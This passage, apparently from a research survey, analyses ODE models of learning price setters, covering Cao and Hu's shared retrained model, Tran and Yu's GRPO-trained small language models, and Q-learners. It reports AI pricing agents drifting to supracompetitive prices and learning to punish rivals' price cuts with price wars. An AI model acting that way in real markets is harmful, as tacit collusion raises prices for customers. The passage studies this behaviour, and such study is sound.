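Differences between agents are, in principle, the easiest of the five failures to fix. The modeller measures each type of agent separately and gives it its own variables, as in a naming game with two models. Even then, prices may keep changing instead of settling. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that names prices with one that states probabilities every round and cannot see its rival's prices. The first agent held a high price, and the second learned to charge just below it. From time to time, the first agent briefly cut its price to win customers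 or returned to the highest price allowed. A useful prediction for such a market would give the length of the cycle and the average price over it.

Neither Keppo and colleagues nor Lee derived a trajectory, a basin or a waiting time in advance. Bichler and colleagues mainly compared outcomes with the Nash price and other algorithms. Like the GPT-4 experiments, these studies are relevant to the assumptions of the ODE method but do not test its predictions.

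### One model retrained on its customers' profits

A learning rate returns once the weights change. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, derive an ODE for two sellers who follow the advice of one shared model, which its provider retrains on their results. The payoffs are those of the shared-pool prisoner's dilemma with growth factor g, with a high price in the role of cooperation. In each round the model leans towards high prices with probability θ, and each seller separately receives the advice that matches this leaning with probability ρ. Retraining raises θ if sellers with high prices earned more on average than sellers with low ones:

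dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) [ average profit at the high price − average profit at the low price ]

With g = 1.5, ρ = 0.85 and θ = 0.5, a low price earns 0.5 more than a high one whatever the rival charges. But a seller who gets high-price advice faces a rival with the same advice 74.5% of the time, so high prices earn 2.62 on average and low prices 2.38. Retraining therefore raises θ, even though high prices earn more on average only because the two sellers' advice is correlated.

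High prices can last only if ρ is above

[ 1 + √((2 − g)/g) ] / 2

which is 0.79 for g = 1.5. Below this value, θ always falls to zero. Above it there are two attractors, one at θ = 0 and one at a high θ. At ρ = 0.85, a model that starts with θ above 0.15 ends at 0.85, and one that starts lower ends at zero.

This is the same threshold that Banchio and Mantegazza found for Q-learners without memory. An epsilon-greedy learner plays its preferred action with probability 1 − ε/2, and substituting this for ρ turns one formula into the other. The high rest point θ also equals the share of time that the Q-learners preferred cooperation, because both are the value at which the two actions earn the same on average. Two separate Q-learners can diverge, which undermined the symmetric analysis. Cao and Hu's equation does not have this weakness because its sellers share one model.

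The simulations show how noise affects which price the sellers end up charging. All runs started at θ = 0.5, well inside the basin of the high price, with 20 runs for each batch size. Sellers ended up at the high price in 15% of runs when the model was retrained after every round, and in 70%, 95% and 100% when batches had 4, 16 and 64 rounds. The first step is so large that if the first batch is a single round in which both sellers charge the low price, θ drops from 0.5 to 0.02, which is in the other basin.

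These runs simulate the equation's own learning rule, not a language model. Providers do not retrain their models on sellers' profits alone, and Cao and Hu put the time between major updates at 6 to 12 months, so 20 updates would take 10 to 20 years. In the June 2026 revision, retitled *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, they add that using different providers pushes the market towards competition. Lee's mixed markets do not test this, because nobody retrained the models between rounds.

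### Price setters trained by reinforcement learning

Tran and Yu changed the weights of real language models in an October 2026 study, training small models, mainly Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, in the duopoly with a Nash price of 1.47. Their method, GRPO, runs a group of eight market sessions, compares the discounted profits that follow each choice with the group's average, and makes choices with above-average results more likely. Each update changes the weights only slightly, so the models are again learning in small steps.

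What the model learned depended on its training partner. Tran and Yu then let two copies of each trained model play each other and forced one copy to cut its price by 10%.

| Training partner | Price between copies, at a cost of 1 | Response to a 10% cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A copy of itself | About 1.50 | None |
| A seller that copies the model's last price | About 2.00 | None |
| A seller that often undercuts | About 2.00 | Matches the cut |

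(The last row describes the first of nine training runs.)

The model trained against copies of itself had learned to add half a unit to its cost. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices in the market by ten, it still added half a unit, so its price fell far below the new Nash price. Its price had therefore been close to the Nash price earlier only because a half-unit markup suited the original price scale.

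The second and third models charge the same price, but only the third responds to a rival's price cut. Its response made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs. Price records from the two pairs would look the same, as with the petrol stations.

In the same market, by contrast, the Q-learners with memory that Tran and Yu trained charged about 1.80 and responded to a price cut with one 1.3 times as large. The language models in self-play behaved more like PPO, which also adjusts action probabilities directly and which moved towards the Nash price in the duopolies of Bichler and colleagues. How a learner updates its weights or estimates may therefore matter more than whether it is a language model.

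Part of the difference comes from how much the learners explore. The model would have profited from answering the undercutting seller with a severe price war, which would have stopped the undercutting for ten rounds. In nine training runs, the model tried such a war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 opportunities and never adopted it. Q-learners discovered the strategy in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience. With the same amount of experience as the model, they discovered it in only one of 50 runs.

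A simple ODE accounts for the slow discovery, though only by analogy, because a language model's choices share weights. In a softmax choice between two actions, the probability x of the better one changes under plain policy-gradient learning at a rate proportional to x²(1 − x)². An action that starts at 0.03%, roughly the frequency of the price wars, takes about 250 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. When Tran and Yu replaced one answer in ten with a price war and trained on the result, the model learned to wage price wars in all four runs. In three of those runs, copies of the model did so mostly in situations like those where the price war had been forced.

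Tran and Yu do not use an ODE to predict any of these outcomes, and no one appears to have derived or tested an ODE limit for language models trained in markets. The nearest result is a theorem in *The Symmetry Trap*, presented at ICML in 2026, which covers gradient learners in other games, where players do best by choosing differently. Learners that start identical stay identical and end at a mixed equilibrium that would be unstable if they differed. Experiments with policy-gradient agents and language models showed sharp changes at the predicted thresholds. However, the prompted language models do not follow a gradient, so their agreement with the theory needs a separate explanation.

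Self-play with one set of weights imposes the same symmetry on the price setters. Training two separate models would remove it. One could test directly for an ODE limit by halving the learning rate, doubling the number of updates, and checking whether the average price follows the same curve in rescaled time while differences between training runs shrink.
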